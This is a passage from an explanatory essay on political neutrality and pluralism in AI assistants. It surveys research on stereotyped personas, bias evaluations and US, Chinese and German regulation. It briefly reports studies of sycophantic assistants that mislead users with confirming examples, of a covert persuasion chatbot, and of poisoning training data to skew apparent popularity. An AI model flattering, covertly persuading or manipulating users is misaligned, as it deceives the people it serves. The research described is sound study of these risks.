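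They then measured how much a person's group explained their answers, using η² (eta-squared), the variation between groups divided by the total variation. It ranges from 0, where knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, to 1, where it predicts the answer perfectly. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figure was about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% in the models. Simulated conservatives mostly agreed with each other about banks, unlike real ones.

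Those are the most extreme cases. On the American survey, the median gap between a model's η² and the human figure ranged from 0.03 to 0.10, depending on the model and the type of prompt. But the exaggeration appeared for nearly every combination of question and group, and the more capable models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

Simulated partisans also exaggerate how real partisans talk. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared simulated posts with those of real users and found that some party hashtags appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often in the simulated ones. One model used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models' self-descriptions as nonbinary, Middle Eastern or Hispanic people were more stereotyped and less varied than those for other groups.

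Defenders of choice can reply that an outlook is different from a group of people. A student who asks for the socialist case for nationalising the banks wants a consistent socialist, and the mixed feelings of the average socialist voter would make the essay worse. Chen and colleagues tested demographic profiles, where stereotyping should be worst. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) instead described people by their values, using short written profiles inferred from some of each person's judgements. These profiles kept more than 70% of the information in those judgements that was useful for predicting the person's other judgements. Groups based on the profiles also predicted people's judgements far better than demographic groups did. An operator who wants a believable character would therefore do better to describe its beliefs than its age, race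 and party.

A somewhat exaggerated character may also be more accurate than what people already believe. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 500 American partisans talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that answered as a typical member of the other party. The chatbots were more extreme than real partisans. The Republican one, for example, was about 0.6 standard deviations less green than actual Republicans. But Democrats had imagined Republicans as much less green than the chatbot, so the conversation still moved them closer to the truth. Participants also warmed to the other party by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale.

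This reply works best for people who start out badly wrong. Republicans started with a more accurate picture of Democrats and learned less. In a later experiment with Democrats, most of the warmth had faded within a week.

### Voices that agree with you

If people can choose any voice, many may choose one that agrees with them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that agreement on opinions was central to which chatbots people liked. Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, warns of a "filter bubble of one", in which a personal assistant protects its user from every unwelcome idea because that is what the user pays for.

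An agreeable assistant can mislead someone without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an assistant that picks examples that fit what the user already suspects. A perfectly rational user would grow more confident with each example without getting closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, people tried to work out the rule behind sets of numbers. Those who saw random examples of the rule sometimes saw numbers that contradicted their guess, while those using the flattering assistant did not.

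Defenders of choice can also draw their best answer from the experiment. Participants who used an ordinary GPT model with no special instructions also became more confident, by an average of 5.4 points, though they had not picked a flattering persona. If the standard assistant already tells people what they want to hear, forcing everyone to use it won't expose them to views that challenge their own.

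Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied personalisation in *Tailored to you* by assigning 992 people to discuss relationship advice with a chatbot every day for five days. Some chatbots had information about the user from a survey or earlier conversations, and others had none. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was changed mainly because they kept using it, and much less because of personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The study covered only five days of relationship advice, so it can't settle how years with a partisan companion would affect someone's politics.

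*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a chatbot that argued against its users' views on a universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks, it had shifted their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, largely because most people rarely gave it a chance to do so. This suggests that a slanted general assistant has less influence than short persuasion experiments imply. The finding is less reassuring for a user who picks a nationalist companion and talks politics with it every night, because each of those conversations gives it a chance to persuade.

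Chosen voices could also bring people into contact with opposing views. In another experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, partisans were willing to spend 9.65 minutes contemplating their own death to avoid a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party, but only 5.06 minutes to avoid one with an opposing chatbot. In a further study, 67% of people who had just talked with an opposing chatbot chose a real conversation with an opponent over thinking about death, compared with 61% of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. However, the researchers had assigned these people to the opposing chatbot, and the evidence on what people like suggests that most users would not seek one out at home.

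Joshi accepts the danger but still wants users to control the setting. Companies have little commercial reason to add disagreement. If governments required it, they would restrict speech and have to inspect some very private conversations to enforce the rule. Joshi thinks governments should set minimum standards on transparency and manipulation, and companies should give people tools for finding other perspectives. This argument treats users as the least bad choosers, and it depends on people wanting the tools.

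### Who decides what is reasonable

All three forms of pluralism need someone to make a decision before the model answers. For Overton pluralism, someone has to list the reasonable answers, and a careless list can present a crank theory as equal to an established one. Steerable pluralism needs a list of permitted outlooks. Sorensen and colleagues admit that either list may be subjective or arbitrary. Distributional pluralism needs a population to match, and they ask which population that would be for a general product like ChatGPT.

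Poole-Dayan and colleagues identify the viewpoints from participants' votes instead of writing the list themselves. This is probably the fairest method so far, but it moves the decision to whoever recruits the participants. Their participants were all English speakers in the United States, so a position common in Nigeria and rare in America would not appear. The score also depends on how the algorithm groups participants. In the gun-control example, if the algorithm had split the large group in favour of stricter laws into two, and the reply satisfied both halves, the same reply's score would rise from 2/6 (0.33) to 3/7 (0.43).

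Voting also doesn't distinguish a minority opinion from a vicious one. Prejudice may be popular enough to count as reasonable under a test based on numbers, which is presumably why Sorensen and colleagues allow extra restrictions from above, for safety and other reasons. At present, the developer usually has to write those restrictions.

Defenders of choice can accept all this and still claim an improvement. A company that permits ninety outlooks and bars ten decides much less for its users than one that permits only its own. That seems right for most people, but the wider choice does little for members of a small sect. No "significant swath" of the population shares their beliefs, and they may have the most to gain from an assistant that understands them.

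And however long the menu, someone who asks about refugees without choosing a voice will still get the default.

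## The view that the assistant should be politically neutral

Another view is that an assistant should be neutral by default and not favour one side of a dispute. If an assistant could achieve this, it would matter much less who writes the rules, because a company, a government and a citizens' panel that all aimed at neutrality should end up with roughly the same assistant.

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), the researcher Jonathan Stray argues for neutrality because a popular assistant has to answer thousands or millions of controversial questions that its designers never foresaw. No designer could work out the right moral stance on all of them for every country, so Stray thinks the fairest default is to treat the people on each side with equal respect. He accepts that some companies will sell assistants that take sides, but he doesn't think a market full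 of them is enough, because it would direct people into filter bubbles that suit their views.

### What neutrality could mean

Philosophers have long debated whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. *Liberal Neutrality* (Patten 2012) sets out the usual versions of neutrality. A policy breaks neutrality of aim if its purpose is to make one way of life more or less successful. It breaks neutrality of justification if the basic reason for it is a judgement about how good a particular way of life is. It breaks neutrality of effect if one way of life gains on its rivals and the state does nothing to offset the gain.

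Neutrality of effect is unattainable. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the philosopher John Rawls called it "undoubtedly impossible" because institutions such as schools inevitably influence the social climate. Joseph Raz similarly argued that any serious political morality affects which ways of life do well. The same is true of an assistant, since even its accurate summary of what refugees cost and contribute will change some readers' minds. Stray points out that a developer could train a model to leave people's voting intentions unchanged. But that model would be optimized to keep people from changing their minds, and it might do so by withholding crucial facts or giving false information.

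A developer satisfies neutrality of aim if it has no political purpose, and neutrality of justification if it relies on no political judgement. But it can meet both standards and still favour one side. Patten gives the example of a state that establishes the majority religion to make the government more respected, without any view on whether the religion is true. The aim and the reason are both neutral, but the state still favours one religion. Similarly, a company could make its assistant favour the governing party to win a contract, while having no opinion of the party.

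Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires a state to be equally accommodating to rival ways of life, whatever happens to them afterwards. Suppose a town opens a field to any team sport. Softball players and cricketers have the same right to use it, but there are too few cricketers to ever get a game. The town has treated them equally even though the effects are unequal. An assistant would meet this standard if it gave each side the same effort, quality of argument and willingness to help. This seems the most realistic of the four for an assistant, though it is harder to measure than in Patten's cases, because nobody has a way to show that two essays are equally good that is as simple as counting hours on a field.

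These philosophers were writing about states, and Patten thinks governments have a reason to be neutral that doesn't apply in the same way to individuals. Some philosophers also deny that respect requires even a state to be neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) describes their objection that people can revise their views, so a state that openly gives them good reasons to do so respects them as rational beings. An assistant that argued for admitting more refugees and explained why could also claim to respect people in this way. Martha Nussbaum replies that some doctrines are so deeply part of people's search for meaning that official disparagement suggests the people themselves are worth less. That gives an assistant a strong reason to be neutral about religion, but a weaker one to be neutral about tariffs.

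### Its own opinion and other people's arguments

An assistant can be neutral in its own voice, in its willingness to argue for other people's views, or in both. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) asks for both. It says one trait the company has used in training is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. It also asks Claude to be willing to argue opposing sides, as Claude's constitution does.

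An assistant could keep its political opinions to itself without being even-handed in what it writes for users, or be even-handed while sharing its opinions. It might never offer an opinion on refugees, yet write a persuasive speech for open borders and a weak one for closed borders. Or it might tell anyone who asks that it favours more refugees, and still write equally good speeches for both sides. Refusing to argue for one side but not the other can be a less visible form of the same slant.

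Another of the traits Anthropic wants its assistant to have is not producing rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda. How far this conflicts with writing persuasive essays on request depends largely on what "unduly" means. A developer whose assistant refused to write campaign propaganda for any party would at least treat the parties alike.

A neutral assistant need not be equally willing to write for every cause. Patten bases neutrality on giving each person a fair opportunity to live by their own values, so he thinks the state need not be neutral toward outlooks that would deny others that opportunity. By the same reasoning, an assistant could write a nationalist's speech about border controls but refuse to write a pamphlet that calls for the persecution of refugees.

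### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes using a survey instead of searching for a neutral point of view. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly represents their view, among others. The best answer is the one that all sides approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and presents it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy.

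Suppose a survey tests three answers to "Should the country take in more refugees?" (These figures are invented.)

| Answer | Approval among people who want fewer | Approval among people who want more |
|---|---|---|
| A: mostly the case for fewer | 82% | 31% |
| B: mostly the case for more | 35% | 80% |
| C: the best case for each | 64% | 62% |

C wins because the gap between the sides is 2 points, compared with 51 for A and 45 for B. A flat refusal to answer might score 15% with both sides, leaving no gap, but C scores higher with both. The formal rule therefore first discards any answer that another one beats on one side without doing worse on the other. It then picks the answer with the smallest gap from those that remain, which economists call the Pareto frontier.

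The rule can give odd results when there are few answers to choose from. A fourth answer that scored 63% and 78% would have one point less approval than C from the first side and sixteen points more from the other. The rule would still choose C because the gap between its two scores is smaller. A rule that maximised the approval of the less satisfied side would choose the fourth answer.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive issues. They took 200 questions from Reddit, some calm and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of leading models from early 2026. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Participants said how far they agreed with the statement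 "I approve of this AI response", and the team converted their replies to a scale from 0 to 1. These were the averages across all the issues:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
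| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer won on 60% of the issues, and no other answer won on more than 15%. Grok's default was almost as even, but both sides liked the balanced answer more. The other four defaults leaned liberal on average, though most defaults pleased conservatives more than liberals on school vouchers and hate speech.

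Each side's approval also fell by only about 0.06 when it got the balanced answer instead of one that argued its own case. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26%, which Stray and colleagues attribute to conservatives objecting to any inclusion of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

Stray's original question was whether people would say that an answer includes their view, which is not quite the same as approving of it. The team also asked about fairness and inclusion, and the replies were strongly correlated. When people rated whether an answer was fair, balance lowered their ratings by 2% or less. So people seem able to recognise a fair answer even when they would have preferred a partisan one.

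### When one side is wrong, or there are more than two

All 20 issues, such as whether to tax carbon, depend on values. A question of fact, such as whether the climate is changing, is a harder test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an answer that plainly says yes gets 90% approval from people who accept this and 20% from those who doubt it, while a vague answer saying that experts disagree gets 45% and 50%. The vague answer scores better because its gap is smaller, even though it is misleading.

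Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments, and think this will push the winning answer towards the facts. In the example, people on the better-informed side do object, and their approval falls by half, but the misleading answer still wins. A third answer could beat it by giving the doubters' best evidence and explaining why it fails, but only if enough doubters said the answer represented them fairly even though it refuted them. Stray and colleagues leave the question of whether they would to future research.

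They also suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust. That may be true, but an assistant still has to decide when to stop balancing opposing views. Under Anthropic's constitution, it stops when the facts are clear, while Stray would let context decide. An assistant normally needn't argue about whether the earth is flat, but he thinks it should include the best flat-earth arguments when talking to a believer, in the hope that the case for a round earth will prove more convincing.

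The rule can handle more than two sides, but someone has to define the sides. In the imaginary country split 50–30–20 between fewer refugees, the same number and more, an answer that covered only "fewer" and "more" might satisfy both groups but annoy the 30 percent who want the same number. A survey that offered only those two options would not reveal this. Including every position would make answers unreadable, and Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups.

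To choose among them, Stray and colleagues suggest a method that represents people rather than ideas. If an answer has room for *k* positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population is guaranteed representation. With three positions, the threshold is 33%, and only the people who want fewer refugees are guaranteed representation. With four, the threshold falls to 25%, and the people who want no change are included too. The people who want more refugees are guaranteed representation only when there are five. Whoever sets the length of the answer therefore helps decide which groups are guaranteed representation.

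Once a small group is included, its approval counts as much as a large one's. Stray and colleagues use this to answer the objection that treating unequal groups equally keeps the weaker one weak. They add that opponents often dispute which of them has more power, and that favouring either would drive the other away. This is a reasonable defence of minorities within the survey, but it doesn't help people outside it. Refugees who have not yet been admitted have the most at stake in the question, but they aren't included in a survey of the country's adults.

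The method can also be manipulated. Stray warns that someone could poison a model's training data to make a fringe position look popular. Lena Slachmuijlder, a peacebuilder writing in Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, worries that people with better access to developers could shape the supposedly neutral default. She considers neutrality a myth and prefers "multi-partiality", a mediator's commitment to engage fairly with every side without treating them all as morally equivalent.

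### The charge that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that an assistant can't avoid taking a position. An answer halfway between left and right is the moderates' position, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. The wish to be neutral itself depends on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. No one could confirm that a developer had achieved neutrality either, because the developer's intentions are hidden and the consequences of its choices are uncertain.

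Neutrality is also technically difficult to achieve. Models learn from text and human ratings that contain biases. Their answers vary from one attempt to the next, so even a model that was neutral on average would sometimes give a slanted reply.

Patten answers the point about values by arguing that one can be neutral for reasons that aren't themselves neutral. The United States, for example, might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. A company could likewise treat both political parties alike because it values tolerance or wants customers from both, without pretending to have no values of its own.

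Fisher and colleagues don't recommend giving up on neutrality either. They follow Raz in holding that it "can be a matter of degree". A standard that nobody can fully meet can still be used to rank the available answers. In the refugee survey, C is a better default than A or B, even though more than a third of each side felt that C left them out.

But this reply depends on an agreed way of ranking answers, and Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality that can conflict. For a single answer, an assistant can refuse, reply without addressing the question directly, present every reasonable view or label its own bias. Across all its answers, it can respond to every user in the same way, mirror each user's politics or publish an account of its leanings. The eighth approach relies on many assistants with different biases. Mirroring directly conflicts with uniform treatment,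 and OpenAI's rule against inferring a user's preferred slant favours uniformity.

Each approach also has drawbacks. Refusal, for example, is clear and treats everyone alike, but it could leave members of a minority unable to find out what their rights are.

An assistant can also be neutral where it shouldn't be. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions that they thought should get a direct answer. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its replies and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Both models are now old, but every developer still has to decide which questions call for balance, and can't use a neutral standard to do it.

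### How researchers measure slant

According to Stray and colleagues, AI companies have been using tests of neutrality to tune their models, partly in response to a July 2025 White House order that government contractors supply "ideologically neutral" AI.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political angles each. On the border, for example, a conservative question is why the military isn't stopping an invasion, and a liberal one is about "racist border militarization". GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, scored the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The scores were based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving a personal opinion, covering the sides unequally and refusing without good reason.

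The older o3 model's worst score was 0.138, and GPT-4o's was 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotional questions produced more bias than calm ones, and strongly worded liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. This figure is reassuring about a typical conversation, but it is low partly because slanted political questions are rare, and it could still mean nearly 100,000 biased replies per billion.

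This test assumes that OpenAI's idea of objectivity is the right one, since the scoring rules come from sample answers that illustrate its Model Spec, though even those answers didn't score zero.

Anthropic's test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A language model then judges whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

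In Anthropic's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of cases, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic used a system prompt for its own models but not for GPT-5 or Gemini, and it notes that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

The paired test assumes that both requests deserve equally good answers. That seems right for persuasive essays, but some pairs ask what research supports a position. If most of the research supports one side, two answers with equally strong evidence would mislead the user about the support for the other side. The test also measures how well the model answers for each side more than what it says in its own voice, though it includes some requests for opinions.

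In a study by the political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models head to head, making 180,126 assessments (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Stanford GSB reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived, particularly among Republicans.

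A study like this relies on readers to see slant, so it could miss a bias that both parties share or an omission that nobody notices. Stray cites research on the "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even careful, balanced coverage as biased against them. That effect can't easily explain why Democrats also saw a lean towards Democrats.

Replacing readers with model judges makes testing cheaper, but the judges may have a slant too. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified "Far Left" content 19.2% of the time and "Far Right" content only 2.0% of the time. Anthropic checked its judge against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. But this agreement doesn't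 show that the judges are right, because two models could make the same mistakes.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) applied Anthropic's approach to 11 models in 16 languages. Three judges from different companies rated the same pairs, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% depending on the judge. That range is wider than the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 in Anthropic's test, so a company's claim to be "95% even-handed" means little unless the company says which judge it used. The judges did agree that gender, immigration and climate change had the most uneven pairs, and the unevenness ran in the same direction in all 11 models.

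In the same study, each model wrote passages for a position, against it and neutrally, and a statistical classifier placed the neutral ones on a scale between the other two. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell as the choice of model did. But 88% of all the variation came from differences between individual passages, mostly because of how the researchers had worded the request. The scale also depends on each model's own arguments, so a weak case for one side would distort the measure of that model's neutrality.

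Some of the slant seems to begin before a developer gives the assistant a character. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well ten models predicted party texts in 37 languages. The models predicted far-right and nationalist texts less well than social-democratic ones, and assistant training barely changed this. Lerner and Yvon assume that a fair model would predict every party's texts equally well, which is debatable because a party's texts might be unusual in style as well as in politics. Still, if the pattern is present after the first stage of training, a developer that does nothing about politics will not get a neutral model.

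Most company tests concentrate on American politics, so they can't detect favouritism between countries. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests how models treat countries in international conflicts, two Qwen3.5 models rejected a scenario's premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. No other model did so in more than 2.8%. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tend to support the side whose language the user writes in. Stray gives the example of a model whose answer about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

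## The view that law and human-rights standards should decide

A developer can't use a neutral standard to determine which questions call for balance and which it should answer directly. Democracies already have institutions that settle such matters for everyone. Parliaments decide which speech is a crime, and courts hear the people affected and publish their reasons. Voters can remove a government whose rules they dislike, but they don't elect the staff who write a model specification. If Lazar is right about where authority comes from, a legislature has a much better claim to it than a company does.

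International agreements extend this argument across borders. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. That covers the person who asks an assistant for a speech, so nobody has to settle whether the assistant itself has a right to speak. (Other international texts are vaguer, such as the UNESCO principles of global citizenship that researchers have used to score AI characters.)

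The Covenant binds states, not companies. The UN Guiding Principles on business and human rights do cover companies, and the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) applies them to AI developers. The Board, whose authority over Facebook Lazar questions, says every company has a responsibility to respect human rights and should look for ways to honour them even when national law conflicts with them.

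### The test for limiting speech

Under Article 19, a state that wants to limit speech must pass a test that lawyers usually divide into four parts. The first is legality, which means the rule must be public, be precise enough for people to follow, and not leave officials free to decide as they like. The second is a legitimate aim, which under the Covenant can only be protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Third, the limit must be necessary, which the UN Human Rights Committee takes to mean that the state can show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and a threat. The fourth is proportionality, which means the state must choose the least intrusive measure that would work, and the damage to free speech must not outweigh the benefit.

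Suppose a country has banned a political party, and someone wants an assistant to speak as a loyal member and praise the party. The ban doesn't settle whether the state may forbid this persona, as two invented cases show.

| | A party whose militia is bombing polling stations | An opposition party banned for insulting the president |
|---|---|---|
| The persona | An operator's bot that posts recruitment speeches to thousands of people | A party member in a novelist's private draft |
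| Legality | Passes if the law defines what it forbids | Fails if the law bans "extremism" without defining it |
| Legitimate aim | Public order and the rights of voters | None, since sparing a president from criticism isn't on the list |
| Necessity | Passes, because the speeches recruit for attacks now under way | Fails, because the draft threatens nobody |
| Proportionality | Blocking the recruitment speeches passes; blocking history lessons about the party does not | Fails, because the state could leave the draft alone at no cost |

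Article 20 of the Covenant also requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. A persona that urged listeners to attack refugees would fall under this prohibition.

The test suits courts better than it suits assistants. A judge has months to consider one speech and knows who gave it and to whom, while an assistant has seconds and can't tell a novelist from a recruiter posing as one. A developer that adopted the test would have to turn it into general rules for the model, and writing those rules would involve much of the judgement that the test was supposed to spare the company from making.

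### What the US government requires

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 23 July 2025, limits which language models federal agencies may buy. The models must be truthful when users ask for facts and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

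Under this exception, a civil servant can ask for a speech in the voice of a nationalist, a diversity trainer or a member of a banned party without the order prohibiting it, because the user prompted the ideological judgement. The order targets slant in the assistant's own voice, and a vendor can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt or model specification.

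But the order's idea of neutrality is lopsided. The only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Its examples are also all of bias in that direction, such as an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. By Patten's standard of equal treatment, a rule requiring neutrality should not single out one side's ideas.

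The guidance implementing the order is more even-handed. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), White House AI adviser David Sacks had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI, but the guidance reads more like the government's rules for high-risk contracts.

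Under the memo, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its risks, help for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for system prompts, bias test results, and details of any changes the vendor made to comply with another country's regulations. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

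Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Energy Department's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) gave its contracting officers their instructions in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, was also drafting a standard contract clause. Under a March draft, contractors would have to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed the principles. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the June draft removed that qualifier, so contractors would have to ensure that it did.

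Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised objections, some about the unbiased-AI principles (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, August 2026). The GSA issued its clause at the start of October, before formal rulemaking, with some changes from public comments (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The clause was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

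All of this concerns what the government buys. The order says the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in ...", and the memo exempts national security systems. But in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a broader policy statement about companies that "surreptitiously" train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise speculative.

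### What China requires

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover every kind of chatbot that companies offer to the public. AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, shows that they exempt research and internal use that doesn't reach the public. Article 4, in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires services to "adhere to the core socialist values" and not to incite subversion of state power.

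A second set of rules deals with personas directly. Five agencies published the rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools that don't do this are not covered, but the 2023 rules still apply to them.

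Some of the new rules resemble consumer protection. Companies may not offer children virtual partners or relatives, and parents must be able to block particular characters. A companion may not flatter users so much that they become dependent on it, and it must remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Providers must also file a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

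The same article that bans excessive flattery also bans content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system, promotes "historical nihilism" (the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that reject its own) or violates core socialist values. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the rules, contains no exception for fiction, satire or teaching. A companion that praised a party banned for opposing the socialist system would almost certainly break the rules, even if the user had invented the character. Training data must also fit core socialist values, so the state's requirements apply from the first layer of decision, before anyone writes a system prompt.

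Fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious cases and up to twice that if someone's life or health is harmed. But regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which would cost a large company far more.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin 辛, 2026) compares a draft of these rules with companion laws in New York and California. In Xin's account, the American laws treat AI as a value-neutral tool, let users decide their relationship with it and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China wants the right values built into the design. China's approach protects lonely users from more harms than the American one does. It also gives officials a phrase, "core socialist values", that is too vague to pass the legality part of the human-rights test. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the treaty's full obligations don't bind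 it.

### What Germany forbids

Germany has a narrower criminal law, passed by an elected parliament. Section 86a of the Criminal Code punishes people who distribute or publicly use the symbols of banned parties and other unconstitutional organisations, including Nazi ones, with a fine or up to three years in prison. Symbols include flags, slogans and forms of greeting. Section 86 covers propaganda. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party, and it has banned two, the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it found the aims of the far-right NPD unconstitutional but declined to ban the party because it had no realistic chance of achieving them.

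The law makes exceptions for art, research, teaching and reporting on history or current events. A history tutor persona could therefore reproduce a Nazi speech for a class. If the same persona greeted strangers with a Nazi slogan on a public network, as Grok might have done in July 2025, whoever was responsible could be prosecuted, provided they acted intentionally. It is less clear whether the law covers private chats, because the offence involves distribution or public use. Praising a banned party is not always a crime, though a separate provision covers some public glorification of Nazi rule.

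The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a similar test under its own treaty, has reached different results on similar symbols. In *Vajnai v. Hungary* (2008), it ruled for a politician whom Hungary had convicted for wearing a red star at a demonstration, because the star also stood for the lawful workers' movement and there was no real danger of a return to communist dictatorship. In *Nix v. Germany* (2018), it rejected a complaint from a blogger whom a German court had convicted for posting a picture of Heinrich Himmler with a swastika armband, in a post attacking a job centre. The court gave great weight to Germany's history. Human-rights law therefore does not give developers a single worldwide list of forbidden symbols.

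### Where the demands conflict

| | US order | German Criminal Code | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Language models that federal agencies buy | Distribution and public use of banned symbols and propaganda | AI services offered to the public in mainland China |
| A persona that praises a banned party | Allowed if the user asks for it | Depends on the symbols, the audience and the purpose | Forbidden if it promotes overthrowing the socialist system |
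| Political values the developer builds in | Forbidden unless the user prompts them or can readily see them | No general rule | Required |

The last row contains the sharpest conflict. A developer that trains a model to uphold core socialist values intentionally encodes an ideological judgement, which the US order forbids unless the developer makes it visible. If that developer wants to sell to a US agency, the agency may ask what the developer changed to satisfy Beijing.

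The obvious solution is to offer separate products in different countries. Social media companies already block a post in the country that forbids it and leave it up elsewhere, and a developer can do something similar with filters or system prompts. That would be enough to avoid showing a swastika to users in Germany. It works much less well for rules about training, because one trained model usually serves customers in many countries and training separate models is expensive. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the 2026 Chinese rules probably don't apply to providers outside China, but the 2023 rules expressly do.

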